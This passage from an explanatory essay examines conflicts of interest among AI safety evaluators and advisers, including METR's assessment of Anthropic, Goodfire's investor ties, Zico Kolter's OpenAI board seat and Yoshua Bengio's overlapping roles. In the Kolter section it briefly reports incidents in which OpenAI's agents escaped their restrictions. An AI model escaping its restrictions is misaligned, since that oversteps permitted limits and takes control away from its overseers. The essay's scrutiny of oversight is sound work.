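The checklist question does not cover future jobs, and this has already mattered. While METR was assessing Anthropic in autumn 2026, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The evaluators correctly answered "No" to the question, since nobody was working for both organizations at once. But Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR apparently revealed the talks even though the checklist did not cover them. Readers could then decide how much to discount the assessment, though they would have had less reason to discount it if METR had also taken the evaluator off the project.

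A less obvious conflict of interest can arise when an assessor has received money from a rival of the company it assesses. OpenAI named the interpretability company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the investment did bias Goodfire, the bias would presumably be against OpenAI, so a reassuring report about OpenAI would deserve more trust than a damning one.

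Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 lets the people who fund evaluators hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The simplest fix would be for each evaluator to list its main donors and ask them whether they, or the charities they control, own shares in the companies it assesses. University groups could do the same. A search found no published reply from the forum by 5 December, but that was only two days after the second post.

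Bak-Coleman and O'Connor have written together on industry influence, so their criticisms are not independent of each other. Both also study this kind of influence for a living, which gives them a career interest in finding it, similar to the one Kumar attributes to critics of AI. Most of the overlaps they describe are still easy to check on the organisations' own websites.

### Zico Kolter, professor and OpenAI director

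Some academics sit on company boards. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and has been on the Alignment Project's advisory board since its launch. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* identified him as a member of OpenAI's board. By September 2026 he was chairing OpenAI's safety and security committee, which has the final say on whether the company releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report based on TechCrunch.

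The UK government's press release announcing OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project named Kolter as one of the fund's expert advisers and described him only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon. The fund's website describes him the same way. Neither page mentioned that he was a director of OpenAI, one of the fund's largest backers, so someone who read either would have taken him for an independent academic. The press release did disclose that another of the seven advisers, Sydney Levine, worked at Google DeepMind.

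Kolter joined the advisory board about seven months before OpenAI announced its grant, which counts against the suspicion that the grant bought his seat. An adviser's ability to help OpenAI is also limited. Peter Kahl, who examined the overlapping roles of AI experts in November 2026, reports that the government told the House of Lords the board has no part in choosing individual projects or in funding decisions.

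But The Alignment Project also states that the advisers will "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. An adviser who helps set priorities can influence which projects fit them without seeing an application. Nobody has shown that Kolter did this in OpenAI's favour. The government could make this easier to judge by listing his OpenAI post and stating whether he steps aside when the fund's business affects the company. The EU would have required at least the disclosure of his post, since members of its scientific panel must declare even unpaid posts at AI companies.

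Kolter's university job is a kind of safeguard on OpenAI's board. His academic career doesn't depend on OpenAI's sales, so he should find it easier than an employee would to stop a release. He also has access to knowledge few professors have.

But the position may limit what Kolter says in public. In September 2026, Sizov reported that Kolter had made no public comment on several incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions. OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of its approach to safety. A director may have to keep quiet about confidential matters, and may do more good by arguing in private, but the public then misses an expert opinion it might otherwise have heard.

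Christiano, who was joining the same committee, instead wrote publicly that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. Becoming a director evidently doesn't prevent all criticism, at least at the start. His warning also counts as testimony against interest, unless OpenAI gains from appearing to appoint its critics.

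### Yoshua Bengio, adviser and grantee

Yoshua Bengio's overlapping roles are mostly in public bodies, so a rule against company ties would not apply to them. He has roles on the EU and UN panels and the International AI Safety Report, and he is on the Alignment Project's advisory board with Kolter. He also founded LawZero, the non-profit with the Alignment Project grant, and leads the project the grant supports.

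The UK government disclosed these facts, but in separate announcements. One listed Bengio as an adviser to the fund, with his posts at the Université de Montréal and Mila, but did not mention LawZero. The other, in which the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants, described LawZero as a non-profit that Bengio had founded, but did not mention that he advised the fund. Readers had to compare the two to see that an adviser's organisation had won a grant.

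In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the government about the advisory board's role in funding decisions, its members' declarations and recusals, and the size of the award. Kahl reports that LawZero was to receive up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff and overheads. The grant goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. The board's role, as the government described it, is a substantial safeguard and also limits Kolter's influence. The government did not answer the question about declarations and recusals.

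Kahl notes that the silence does not mean there were no declarations. But keeping advisers away from individual grants does not rule out earlier influence. The institute published the first call for proposals on the day it announced the advisory board. If it had already consulted the advisers, they could have shaped the priorities under which their own organisations would later apply. Otherwise, this concern would apply only from the second round. The government could settle this by giving the dates of any consultation.

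Bengio also has ties to other backers of the fund. According to Kahl, he chairs the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which helps pay for the Alignment Project, and has held advisory roles with Canada's federal government since 2019. The connection may have been useful, since someone who knows both governments' plans can help them avoid paying for the same work twice. But it makes it harder for outsiders to tell how many separate judgements led to the decision to support one line of research.

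Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. The officials who award a contract check that contract, a grant panel checks applications, and those who appoint an adviser check the adviser's suitability. Each can follow its own rules without anyone considering the expert's roles together. Kahl asks each institution to consider an expert's other roles where they affect the job it is offering, rather than assume that someone else has. He does not want a global supervisor of experts.

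The British government has published such details before. McDonald released them for Matt Clifford, the former chair of ARIA, which also backs the Alignment Project, but only after MPs demanded answers.

Kahl raises a more speculative worry about how one person comes to hold so many posts. When Britain appointed Bengio to chair the safety report, it cited his membership of a UN advisory board among his credentials. Recognition tends to attract more recognition, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. Several governments may have judged Bengio's work separately, or the later ones may have relied on the earlier ones' judgment. Kahl observes that outsiders cannot tell which happened.
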